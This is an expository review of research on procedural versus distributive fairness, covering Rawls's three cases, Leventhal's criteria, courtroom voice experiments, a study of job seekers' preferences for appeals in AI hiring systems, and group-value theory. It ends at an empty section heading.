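# Procedural and distributive fairness: why the way a thing is allocated changes how fair the result seems

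## Fair outcomes and fair procedures

When people share out goods, money or duties, distributive fairness is the fairness of what each person gets, and procedural fairness is the fairness of how the group or authority decided it. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists all use the distinction. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people's opinion of an outcome depends partly on the procedure that led to it.

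Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, works with a small example from fair division, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how to share things out. Three people want four items, and each person's values for the items add up to 30 points:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 6 |

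Suppose the three people take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, each picking the item they most want from what is left. Computer scientists call this method round robin. Person 1 takes C, person 2 takes D, person 3 takes B, and person 1 gets A, the last item. Now suppose instead that all three type their point values into a website, and a program computes the same allocation. Person 2 gets only 8 points out of 30 either way, but may feel differently about choosing D after seeing C taken than about having a program assign it.

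Hosseini goes a step further. If persons 1 and 2 swap C and D, person 1 loses nothing (both are worth 10 to that person) and person 2 gains a point, so the swapped allocation is better on paper. Hosseini suggests that people may nonetheless find the unswapped one fairer, because round robin produced it. This is a conjecture with no experiment behind it, and the example is not quite clean: person 1 could just as well have picked D first, and then taking turns would have led to the better allocation too. Hosseini also asks, as an open question, whether people see distributed algorithms, in which the participants carry out the steps themselves, as fairer than centralised ones, in which they report their preferences and one place computes everything. ("Distributed" here has nothing to do with "distributive".)

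### Standards for outcomes

People who call a share unfair are judging it by some standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* lists the usual ones as equality, desert and need. Psychologists mostly study desert under the name "equity", which the sociologist George Homans expressed as a formula in 1961. Bar-Hillel (1992) quotes it in *Judgments of Distributive Justice* as P1/P2 = R1/R2, which means that two people's rewards (R) should be in the same ratio as whatever P measures about them, such as their work.

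Bar-Hillel tested the rule with survey questions about small cases, including one about twelve grapefruit. Dividing twelve grapefruit is enough to show how the standards differ. If one person spent four hours picking them and another spent two, the first gets eight and the second gets four under equity, while each gets six under equality. If the second person has scurvy and needs nine, a division by need gives that person nine, regardless of the hours worked. All three divisions are defensible. Researchers in fair division add formal standards, such as envy-freeness, which holds when nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

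Equity dominated early psychological research on fairness. The workplace researcher J. Stacy Adams argued that people judge equity by comparison, and Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* summarises his 1963 finding that employees did not consider their rewards fair if they put in more than their colleagues. But *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, points out that equity explains judgments about pay well but works badly outside markets, where people often go by equality, need or some mixture. Equity theorists also predicted more resentment and rebellion than there is. People may accept many outcomes that equity theory predicts should anger them because of how those outcomes came about, a possible reason the theory largely left out.

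### Standards for procedures

That gap began to close in the 1970s. Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, trace the change to several groups working at about the same time. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes and found that the procedure affected how satisfied the disputants were with the verdict, an effect they explained by the control that a procedure leaves to the parties. Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist, came from research on how people allocate rewards, and in 1980 proposed six criteria by which people might judge an allocation procedure. A housing office that ranks families for flats can illustrate them:

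- Consistency: the same rules apply to everyone and over time. The office breaks this one if it asks one family for proof of income and lets the next family off.
- Freedom from bias: decision-makers keep self-interest and preconceptions out of it. An officer whose cousin is on the list passes the file to a colleague.
- Accuracy: decisions rest on good information. The office finds out how many children live in a household before ranking it.
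- Correctability: there is a way to reverse mistakes. A family that dropped forty places because of a typing error can appeal.
- Representation: the procedure reflects the concerns of everyone it affects. Wheelchair users have a say in how the office awards points.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits people's moral values. Reading applicants' private messages might make the ranking more accurate and would still fail here.

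Leventhal was mostly speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse note, but later work supported much of his list. In 1986 Jerald Greenberg asked managers to describe fair and unfair performance evaluations they had received. Their answers included the chance to appeal and consistent standards, which are on Leventhal's list, and two-way communication, which is not. Leventhal also expected some criteria to matter more in some situations than in others. Tom Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) supports this, showing that citizens' idea of a fair legal procedure varied with the situation but not with the kind of people they were.

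The criteria favor neither taking turns nor a computed division overall. When people take turns, Person 1 chooses first and also gets a second item, which looks inconsistent unless chance or an agreed rule set the order. But people who pick for themselves act on what they want at that moment, while the program is only as accurate as the numbers typed into it. Mistakes are easier to undo with the program, since someone can correct a number and run it again.

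### Rawls's three cases

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) uses two questions to distinguish three relationships between the justice of a procedure and the justice of its outcome. The first is whether there is a standard for the right outcome that does not depend on the procedure. The second is whether, if there is, anyone can design a procedure that is sure to meet it.

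Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce that outcome. Suppose some people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. The cutter expects the others to take the larger pieces first, so cutting equal slices gets the cutter the most cake. This assumes the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as possible. With two people, this is the familiar rule that one cuts and the other chooses. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

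A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It again has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant only if the defendant committed the crime. But no set of rules can guarantee that result, and a court can follow all of them carefully and still convict an innocent person.

Unlike the other kinds, pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. Four friends start with $50 each and make a series of bets. Nobody cheats, everyone plays voluntarily, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. At the end one of them has $200. There is no separate fact about who ought to have the money, and the distribution is fair (or "at least not unfair", as Rawls puts it) because fair bets led to it. Rawls concludes that people must actually carry out the procedure for it to make the result fair. Any split of the $200 could have come out of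 fair bets, so if that possibility were enough to make a split fair, every split would be fair, including one where a player stole the pot.

According to *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, the procedures for the cake and the trial are just because of the outcomes they produce, while the outcome of the bets is just because of the procedure that produced it. If the cake and the trial were the only cases, process would matter only for its results. A machine that cut equal slices would do as well as a person with a knife, and a more reliable method of finding the guilty would be a better trial. With the bets, it makes no sense to ask whether the process matters apart from the result, because only the process makes the result fair.

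Many philosophers think such a procedure can matter for more than its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a procedure that people designed to get just results may also have properties that make it just in itself, so reaching the same result another way could be objectionable. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021) describe the dispute in legal philosophy in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*. Instrumentalists, among whom they count Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, hold that fair procedures exist to prevent wrong decisions. Dworkin thinks an unfair procedure does no moral harm beyond the harm of a mistaken decision. Dignitarians such as Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron hold that a hearing also respects people as agents who can reason and explain themselves.

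If a defendant's guilt is certain, a hearing cannot change the verdict, so an instrumentalist has no obvious reason to insist on one, but a dignitarian thinks that refusing it is an injustice in itself. As in the example of the four items, the result is fixed and only the way of reaching it differs. A dignitarian therefore has at least some reason to care whether person 2 chose item D or merely received it.

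Rawls gives little support for treating the division of the four items as a case of pure procedural justice, in which turns that people really took would make the result fair and turns that a program merely simulated would not. He applied pure procedural justice to the institutions of a whole society. He used the term allocative justice for dividing a given stock of things among particular people with known desires, and he thought it natural to divide them according to desires and needs, which is a standard for outcomes. Still, several allocations may meet that standard, and nothing in Rawls's argument rules out using a procedure to choose among them.

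### Being fair and seeming fair

Psychologists measure perceived fairness, meaning how fair people judge a result or a procedure to be, which is separate from whether it is fair. According to Meyerson and colleagues, Tyler, the most prolific researcher in the field, explains that he studies why people feel obliged to obey the law and leaves open whether they ought to.

MacCoun tells a story that shows why the gap matters. In a lawsuit over an injury, the lawyers for both sides had worked out a settlement with no clients in the room. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse it, because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her on the witness chair. She told her story, and then she agreed to the settlement. The lawyers had fixed the terms before she opened her mouth. If they were fair, they were fair before she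 spoke, and if they were too low, her feeling better about them did not raise them by a dollar. (A dignitarian might say that she was owed a hearing, but presumably one that could have made a difference.)

Employers and governments can easily offer people courtesy and a chance to speak. Critics of the field, whom MacCoun takes seriously, worry that this may keep people content with unjust outcomes. They call this "false consciousness", a term borrowed from Marxism. MacCoun suggests that researchers can test for it without first deciding what justice requires, by comparing how much influence people believe they had with how much they actually had.

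A finding that people prefer to take turns would be useful to anyone who wants people to accept a division and stick to it, but it would not prove that taking turns is fairer.

### Measuring the fair process effect

The fair process effect is the finding that people judge the same outcome more favourably when it came from a procedure they consider fair. Robert Folger and colleagues coined the term in 1979 for a narrower effect, in which people are more satisfied when they have a voice, meaning a chance to state their views to whoever decides. Later authors widened the term, and Van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect*, define it as the positive influence of procedural fairness on how people evaluate outcomes.

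The basic experiment holds the outcome constant, varies the procedure and asks for ratings. In *The egocentric nature of procedural justice*, for example, Van Prooijen, De Cremer and colleagues (2008) gave some participants a voice in a decision and denied it to others, then asked how fair and how just the treatment was. To show the fair process effect in the strict sense, a study must ask people to rate the outcome, not just the procedure. Even then, people may answer differently when asked whether the outcome is fair than when asked whether they are satisfied with it. Researchers also ask about willingness to accept the decision and desire for revenge. *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions* (Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak, 2023) also mentions trust in the authorities and intentions to protest.

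Ratings take little effort to give, and someone who is generally content may tick high numbers all the way down the page. One alternative is to see which procedure people choose. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to clear its courts, but cases took longer. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, reports that private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, because people who would once have settled now went to a hearing. Their most common reason was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning. This is good but imperfect evidence of choice, since the programme was mandatory for eligible cases and some people may just have gone along with it. An experimenter can get a firmer measure by charging participants some of their earnings to vote for the procedure they prefer.

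Choices and ratings can also disagree even when people are honest. MacCoun describes work by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one that would get them the best outcome, while people looking back on a procedure judged it by how well they had been treated. Researchers who ask people only before or only after a procedure may therefore detect just one of these concerns.

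The last kind of measure is what people do afterwards. In US federal courts in nine states, litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Their decision to accept had a standardised association of .47 with how fair they thought the procedure was, but only .20 with the size of the award (0 means no association). In a survey of 996 workers who had lost their jobs, whether they sued was more strongly related to how the employer had treated them during the dismissal than to how much they could expect to win. Neither study randomly assigned people to fair or unfair treatment, so neither can establish cause by itself. According to Van den Bos (2023), in *Basic Review*, laboratory studies can show that procedures cause the reactions, and workplace studies show that the effect matters outside the laboratory.

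Behaviour does not always follow attitude, though. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. People's acceptance of the outcome was associated at .46 with trust in the authorities' motives, .32 with fair treatment and .09 with the fairness of the outcome. For actual compliance, the corresponding figures were .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of punishment can make people comply with a decision but not accept it.

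## Voice and control over the decision

### Adversarial and inquisitorial hearings

English and American courts hold adversarial trials, in which each side gathers its own evidence and has a lawyer argue its case while the judge mostly listens. In the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry and asks most of the questions. Thibaut and Walker, whose simulated disputes helped turn psychologists' attention to procedures, wanted to know which kind of trial works better and which people consider fairer.

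In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment in which students were accused of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest unsure. Each student then went through one kind of hearing and heard a verdict. The students rated the adversarial hearing as fairer and more satisfying, and so did students who had only watched. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts of Interest*, Lind, Kurtz and colleagues (1980) made the accusation feel more real. They convinced 111 male students that they were charged with wrongdoing, which the men knew they had not committed, and then tried them. The men thought the adversarial trial was fairer. They also thought its verdict was fairer and more accurate, which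 is the fair process effect in the strict sense.

An adversarial hearing differs from an inquisitorial one in several ways, so Thibaut and Walker added its features one at a time. Students on trial were more satisfied with two lawyers than with one, more satisfied again if their lawyer was on their side and not the court's, and more satisfied still if they could choose the lawyer. Each step increased satisfaction by about the same amount. Only the second lawyer mattered to students who were just watching. In another study, Thibaut and Walker asked some students to pick a procedure before they knew which side they would be on, borrowing Rawls's idea that people should judge rules without knowing how they will fare under them. These students also preferred the adversarial hearing, so the preference does not come only from people who expect it to help their side.

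Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but thought the inquisitorial hearings in them were sometimes a parody. In real European courts, opposing lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses once the judge has finished. In some experiments, the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties and stopped after deciding there were enough facts. Students who disliked this were probably objecting to having almost no say, and might not have minded a real German court.

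The preference is not universal either. Thibaut and Walker found it among students in the United States, England, France and Germany. But Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, cites later work by Anderson and Otto in which Dutch participants preferred inquisitorial hearings and considered them fairer. Austin and Tobiasen found that people rate the two kinds of hearing as equally fair if they believe the court carries out the procedure reasonably.

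### Process control and decision control

Thibaut and Walker came to think that "adversarial" was the wrong label for what people liked. In a 1978 article, *A Theory of Procedure*, they instead classified procedures by who controls what. Process control is influence over the information and arguments that the decision rests on. Decision control is influence over the decision itself. Sevier's account of the article gives three main combinations:

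| Procedure | Who controls the information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Inquisitorial hearing | The judge | The judge |
| Adversarial hearing | The two sides | The judge |
| Bargaining | The two sides | The two sides |

The four-item division in Hosseini's example fits this scheme fairly well. Someone who types point values into a website has process control, since the program uses those numbers, but the program determines who gets what. Someone who takes turns picking items has decision control over each of their picks, but can choose only from what the others have left. So evidence that people like to be heard doesn't by itself show that they would rather pick for themselves.

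The theory also explains why anyone should want process control. Thibaut and Walker thought that legal disputes differed from those in which both sides want to find the right answer, as when two scientists disagree about a measurement. If two sisters both want their mother's house, no ruling will strike both of them as correct, and the best a judge can do is divide things fairly. Each sister knows best what she did for her mother and what she needs, so each should present her own case. But their interests conflict, so somebody neutral should decide. Thibaut and Walker knew that this arrangement has a drawback, because people leave out facts that hurt them. In their experiment with Allan Lind, students who acted as advocates for one side passed on almost none of the unfavourable facts they had found.

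The instrumental explanation of voice is that people want a say because it improves their result. This does not assume they are greedy, since someone may want to be heard only to get a fair share. But it does imply that a say is valuable only to the extent that it is likely to improve the result.

Thibaut and Walker's own group tested the distinction between the two kinds of control, with mixed results. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, gave 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg a case in which one man accused another of assault. Ten statements favoured the accuser and four favoured the accused, and the winning side would get five dollars. The students read about twelve procedures, ranging from bargaining to a hearing run entirely by a judge. Some rated how similar each procedure was to every other, and the researchers used these ratings to work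 out which differences the students had noticed, without suggesting any to them.

In both cities, the students mainly distinguished procedures by whether a third party made the final decision. Students in Chapel Hill generally wanted a third party to decide and liked the adversarial hearing best. Students in Hamburg preferred mediation, in which the third party only helps, and even those playing the judge did not want to make the decision. Both groups liked procedures that gave the side with the stronger evidence more opportunity to present it. The researchers had predicted that process control would show up as a separate distinction, but it did not. Their explanation may well be right, although they thought of it only after seeing the data. They suggested that students may have taken the phrase "control over the process of evidence presentation" to mean control over formalities.

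People with real lawsuits have preferences more like those of the students in Chapel Hill. Shestowsky (2016), in *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their civil cases began. They preferred procedures in which a third party has control, and they especially liked having a lawyer speak for them. They least liked procedures in which they would talk freely with the other side. This casts doubt on the idea that people prefer dividing things themselves because it gives them more control. Many people would rather hand the decision to somebody else, at least in a bitter dispute, though roommates dividing furniture may feel differently.

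### Being heard when it makes no difference

If people want a say only for what it gets them, as the instrumental explanation holds, they should not care about it when it gets them nothing. Robert Folger published an early test of this in 1977. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that he found voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. This finding counts against the instrumental explanation but does not refute it, because people may have valued the chance of a better outcome even though they did not get one.

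In *Decision Control and Process Control Effects on Procedural Fairness Judgments*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) put 119 students into an apparent conflict with another student and gave them a hearing with either a lot of process control or a little. The decision was binding for some students but not for others. Students judged the hearing with more process control fairer in both cases. The result for non-binding decisions is harder to explain on a simple instrumental view, because students who do not have to accept a decision have less need to influence it.

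The best-known test is a 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, in which an experimenter set students a goal for a piece of work. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled on the goal, some gave it after the goal was fixed, and some never gave it. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, followed by those who spoke afterward and then those who never spoke.

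Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was fairer than students who spoke after it. Both groups had their say, but only the first could affect the goal, which suggests that influence matters. Thibaut and Walker's theory has more trouble explaining why students who spoke after the decision thought the procedure was fairer than students who didn't speak at all, since neither group could change anything. Unless the students who spoke too late mistakenly thought they had influence, they must have valued something else about speaking, which many psychologists think is the respect it signals.

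### Overrating one's own influence

Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, mention earlier research by Debra Shapiro and Jeanne Brett suggesting that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect their outcome. If so, the students who spoke too late in the 1990 experiment may have mistakenly hoped to influence theirs, and the instrumental explanation can still be defended as an account of what people believe.

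People misjudge their chances of winning when they think mostly about themselves. Hildreth and colleagues describe a study in which participants put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70% for a quiz about TV sitcoms and at 6% for a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon, even though an easy quiz is easy for the opponent too. Similarly, if everyone in a contest gets to plead their case, everyone may expect to win, although the number of prizes stays the same.

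To test this, Hildreth and colleagues had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then wrote about why their ideas were more creative than other people's. The experimenter told the rest that participants normally had a chance to do this but that they would skip it, and asked them to write about their hometown instead. Before hearing the results, all the students rated their chances of winning and how fair the procedure was. A second contest, with 355 people and a chance at $50 gift certificates, added a third group, who wrote about their hometown without being told they had missed anything.

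Voice made people overconfident. In the first contest, the expectation of winning was about half a point higher on a standardised scale among people who had made their case. The second contest showed a similar but smaller difference. Voice also made the procedure seem fairer. In the first contest, the average fairness rating was 6.88 out of 8 with voice and 6.48 without it. In the second, the average was 6.58 with voice, 6.28 for people who heard nothing about it and 6.09 for people who knew they had missed out.

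But the overconfidence does not seem to have made the procedure look fairer. People who were surer of winning gave barely higher fairness ratings, with a correlation of .035 in the first contest and .115 in the second. Formal tests also found no sign that voice had raised fairness ratings by raising expectations. In the second contest, feeling valued explained part of the difference in ratings between people who had a voice and people who knew they had lost one, but it did not explain the difference between people who had a voice and people who had heard nothing about one.

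This is good evidence against overconfidence as the main explanation, but the study does not fully test the argument. Everyone with a voice spoke before the judging, so the study does not show what people believe when they speak too late to affect it. The researchers randomly assigned voice but not confidence, so the second half of the argument rests on correlations.

### Giving money to the decision-maker

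Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, used money as well as ratings to measure how people react to being heard. They put students in groups of three, with the roles X, Y and A. X and Y did a dull job, counting zeros on a screen, and together earned 2,000 points (€10). X completed twelve screens and Y four, and X's screens paid three times as much. X could therefore claim 1,800 points based on money earned or 1,500 based on screens completed, while Y could argue for an equal split. A, who did no counting and got a flat fee, had to divide the points "in a fair way".

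In one version of the experiment, X had no say. In another, X told A what division would be fair, and in a third, X could also add a written message of up to 800 characters. X then unexpectedly received another 1,000 points and could give any number of them to A, who had no say, in what economists call a dictator game. X did not yet know how A had divided the first 2,000 points, and had to state a gift for each of the 21 divisions A could have chosen. The researchers could therefore compare gifts between versions for the same division.

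When X had no voice, X gave A an average of 103 points. The average was 210 when X could only name a number and 181 when X could also write a message, so adding the message did not increase giving. X gave more with a voice even when A left X with somewhat less than half of the points. The difference became unreliable only at extreme divisions, such as those that left X with less than a quarter.

Overconfidence has little to do with this result. People with a voice felt they had more influence, rating it at 5.6 or 5.0 out of 10 depending on the version, against 1.9 for people without one. But they expected to receive fewer points, about 1,230 against 1,334. This conflicts with the finding from the creativity contests that voice raises expectations, perhaps because arguing that one deserves a prize encourages more optimism than naming a fair division. Still, both studies found that voice can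 improve people's reactions for reasons other than higher expectations.

Nor did X's gain from speaking. A's actually gave less to X's who had spoken, and those X's ended up with less money overall. They still rated the outcome as fairer, at 6.8 or 7.3 out of 10 against 5.3. (Y never got to speak in any version, which did not stop X from calling the procedure fair.)

The generosity came almost entirely from women. Their average gift rose from 107 points to 282 or 232, while men gave between 100 and 107 in every version. Kleine and colleagues had not predicted this difference between women and men, and with about 30 X's in each version it may not hold up. When they ran the experiment with a charity receiving the gift in place of A, people with a voice gave 197 points and people without one gave 184, a difference small enough to be chance. So having a voice does not seem to make people more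 generous in general, and the extra money looks like thanks to the person who listened. If so, part of the effect could disappear when nobody is listening, as when people enter their preferences into a program. Voice also did not reliably raise the fairness ratings in the charity version, so the ratings depend on more than whether people got to speak.

### Appeals in automated hiring

Wang and colleagues ran what may be the sharpest recent test, using AI screening of job applications. Employers increasingly use these systems, and some systems reject people before a human has read anything. An applicant might want a right of appeal to correct mistakes, or might want it whether or not mistakes are common. If correcting mistakes is the only reason, applicants should value an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes.

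The researchers showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether a human made the decision and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human after a rejection, an opt-out (a human evaluation from the start) and an independent audit for bias. The researchers randomized each feature independently, so they could measure how much job seekers valued a procedure separately from how much they valued accuracy.

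| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of choosing it | How much that effect changes as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | |
| A human decides, with help from AI | +0.272 | −0.046 |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 |

People were about 28 percentage points more likely to choose a system with the lowest error rate than one with the highest. Putting a human in charge mattered about as much. Allowing appeals raised the chance that people would choose a system by about 16 points, and the effect was nearly the same whether the system made few mistakes or many.

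A study can fail to find a change because it is too small or too noisy, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for each change, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and counted the change as negligible only if the whole interval fell within those limits. The appeal passed easily, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.022, and the opt-out and the audit passed too. The 0.05 limit is a matter of judgment and is almost a third of the appeal's total effect, but the appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a limit of 0.03.

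Human involvement did not pass, because people valued it less at the highest error rate. If they wanted a human mainly to catch errors, one would expect them to value it more there. But the fall is not statistically significant under another common way of analysing the choices, so it is weak evidence.

By a rough calculation, these results are far from what we would expect if applicants valued appeals only for correcting errors. If applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, an appeal would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. Each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 0.014 in this study, so the appeal should have been worth about 0.07 in the more accurate system and 0.21 in the less accurate one. It was actually worth 0.15 at the 10% error rate and no more at 30%. If applicants instead expect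 appeals to reverse only one wrongful rejection in ten, the predicted rise is about 0.03, which is harder to rule out, but correcting errors would then account for only a small part of why they want an appeal.

The calculation assumes that appeals work equally well in every system, but the experiment included no information about how well appeals work. Applicants may think that a company whose system makes many mistakes will also handle appeals badly. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Either belief could keep the value people place on an appeal the same at every error rate, even if they cared only about correcting mistakes.

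People comparing six features on a screen may simply count the attractive ones without working out how they interact, in which case they would value an appeal equally at any error rate. Afterwards, 92% correctly said that the error rate had varied, but noticing this is easier than working out what it implies for an appeal. The choices were also imaginary, and appeals in the experiment took no time or effort. An applicant who has to spend an evening writing a real appeal may care a good deal more about whether it is likely to succeed.

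Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so appeals always had errors to correct. A system that made no mistakes would have given a cleaner test. Some evidence also points the other way. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and others in which people valued understanding an AI system's decisions at every level of accuracy, but rated this as less important when the system was more accurate. Understanding a decision differs from being able to contest it, but the result suggests that people may care somewhat less about procedure when they trust the outcome.

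## Respect, neutrality and standing in the group

In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler published group-value theory, which can explain why people value a say even when it comes too late to change anything, as students did in the 1990 experiment. According to the theory, people care about their place in the groups they belong to, and they look for clues about it in how the group makes decisions. An employee whose manager hears her out about the holiday schedule takes it as a sign that she counts at the firm. If the manager talks over her, she concludes the opposite, even if she gets the same two weeks off.

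According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, being heard helps in two ways, even when it doesn't change the decision. Speaking up lets people take part in the life of the group, and having others listen suggests that they think the speaker is worth listening to.

### From treatment to acceptance

In 1992 Tyler and Lind developed the theory into a relational model of authority, meant to explain why people obey. Judges, managers and police officers represent a group, so people take an officer's manner as evidence of what the wider group thinks of them. The model gives most weight to three judgments, which the housing office that ranks families for flats can illustrate:

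- Neutrality: the belief that decisions rest on an open and accurate assessment of the facts. The officer checks the same documents for every family.
- Trust in the decision-maker's motives: the belief that the authority considers people's needs and is trying to be fair. The officer asks why a family needs a ground-floor flat.
- Recognition of standing: the feeling that the authority shows people the dignity and respect due to full members of the group. The officer doesn't take phone calls while the family is explaining.

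Suppose the family ends up fortieth on the list. According to the model, they infer how the community regards them from the way the officer treats them, and they judge the procedure fair or unfair accordingly. That judgment makes them more or less willing to accept fortieth place.

The instrumental explanation can account for some of this too, since an officer who respects a family may also be more likely to find them a flat. Heuer, Penrod and colleagues, in *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice*, asked Salvadorans about their government and about a procedure for victims of rights violations, and asked Americans about a recent encounter with another person. In both countries, trust, neutrality and standing seemed to matter partly because of the outcomes people associated with them. A strong link between respect and judged fairness therefore doesn't prove that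 people value respect as a sign of their standing.

### Disputes without a third party

Most early research involved someone with power over the parties, such as a judge or a boss, but roommates taking turns to pick furniture have no such person. Lind, Tyler and Huo asked whether judgments of trust, neutrality and standing also matter when two people settle a dispute by themselves. They expected people to give most weight to whatever they had most reason to worry about. Trust should matter more when there is a third party, who could abuse their power. Neutrality and standing should matter more when the two sides are on their own, because an opponent is unlikely to be neutral and a quarrel can end a friendship.

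They first asked more than 700 students in Berkeley, Osnabrück and Hong Kong to recall a recent dispute. Only 74 had relied mainly on a mediator or arbitrator, while 637 had mainly argued or negotiated with the other person. These groups may have differed from the start, since people who value trust may seek out an outsider they trust. They therefore ran a second study, in which 345 students in Berkeley and Sendai, Japan, imagined a dispute over a debt or an insult, and each student rated persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration as ways to settle it.

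| Correlation with judged fairness | With a third party | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, recalled disputes | .73 | .56 |
| Trust, imagined disputes | .31 | .20 |
| Neutrality, imagined disputes | .43 | .57 |

All these correlations are well above zero, so people seem to judge a private negotiation by much the same things as a hearing. Trust mattered more with a third party in both studies, as predicted. Neutrality mattered more without a third party in the imagined disputes, but its importance did not reliably differ in the recalled ones. The prediction about standing failed in both studies. Students rated persuasion and negotiation as slightly fairer than mediation and arbitration (5.05 against 4.71 out of 7). The litigants in Shestowsky's survey, however, preferred to have a third party in control.

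Standing was more closely related to fairness among the American students than among the Japanese (.66 against .35), but no other difference between countries in the weight of these judgments was reliable.

The two studies also bear on why people like to have a say. In the recalled disputes, the correlation between having a say and judged fairness fell from .57 to .10 after the researchers adjusted for trust, neutrality and standing. In the imagined disputes, it fell from .40 to .03. We would expect these drops if having a say makes a procedure seem fair mainly by making people feel that others respect them and deal with them honestly.

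But some of the questions about voice and trust were nearly the same. In the first study, one of the two voice items was "My views were considered and taken into account", and one of the two trust items was "What I wanted was considered in arriving at a solution". Anyone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, so voice was bound to predict less after an adjustment for trust. This overlap can't explain everything, because in the imagined disputes trust added nothing to the prediction of fairness once the other judgments were included, and the correlation between voice and fairness still fell sharply.

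A bigger problem for group-value theory is that none of these questions were about group membership. The items on standing covered whether the dispute ended in a dignified way and whether the process protected the person's rights, both of which people might want even from a stranger they will never see again.

### Agreeing on procedures while disagreeing on policy

People who want different things may still agree that a government decides fairly if they care about how an authority treats them as well as what they gain. Tyler (1994), in *Governing amid Diversity*, tested this in the San Francisco Bay Area. Interviewers phoned 502 adults and described a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. The committee represented either all points of view or mostly one side, and it either held hearings where everyone could speak or met behind closed doors. It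 then recommended either ending or keeping the aid. Another 502 people, 30% of them African American, heard a similar story about job training for black workers.

A balanced committee and open hearings both made the procedure seem fairer and made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported the recommendation. The effect on willingness to vote did not differ reliably between people who agreed with the recommendation and people who didn't. Agreeing with the recommendation mattered far more than either feature. Going by Tyler's published figures, agreement accounts for about 15% of the variation in willingness to vote for the candidate in the abortion case, while the two features together account for about 3%. In the job-training case, the shares are about 9% and 4%.

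Tyler also asked the second group about the real Congress. People who thought Congress was more neutral tended to feel more obliged to obey federal law (.26), as did, to a lesser extent, people who thought it cared about citizens' rights (.11). Whether they thought Congress's decisions favoured people like them had no reliable association with how obliged they felt.

Tyler then checked whether people judged the fairness of Congress's procedures differently depending on their race, gender, education, income, age or ideology. He compared how much weight they gave to neutrality, trust, standing, voice and favourable outcomes, and none of the thirty comparisons showed a reliable difference. This is encouraging, especially since Kenneth Rasinski had found in 1987 that liberals stress equality when judging whether a policy is fair, while conservatives stress merit. But Tyler didn't use an equivalence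 test like the one in the hiring study, so he can't rule out differences large enough to matter. The second sample also included only black and white residents of one fairly liberal region.

It is less clear that fair procedures sustain support for an institution as a whole. According to Tyler, Mondak's experiment on the Supreme Court in *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993) found that varying the fairness of the Court's procedure did not change how legitimate people thought the Court was. Tyler's own experiments found an effect on votes for individual politicians, but his evidence about Congress as a whole comes from the survey.

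### Do people report respect because they like the result?

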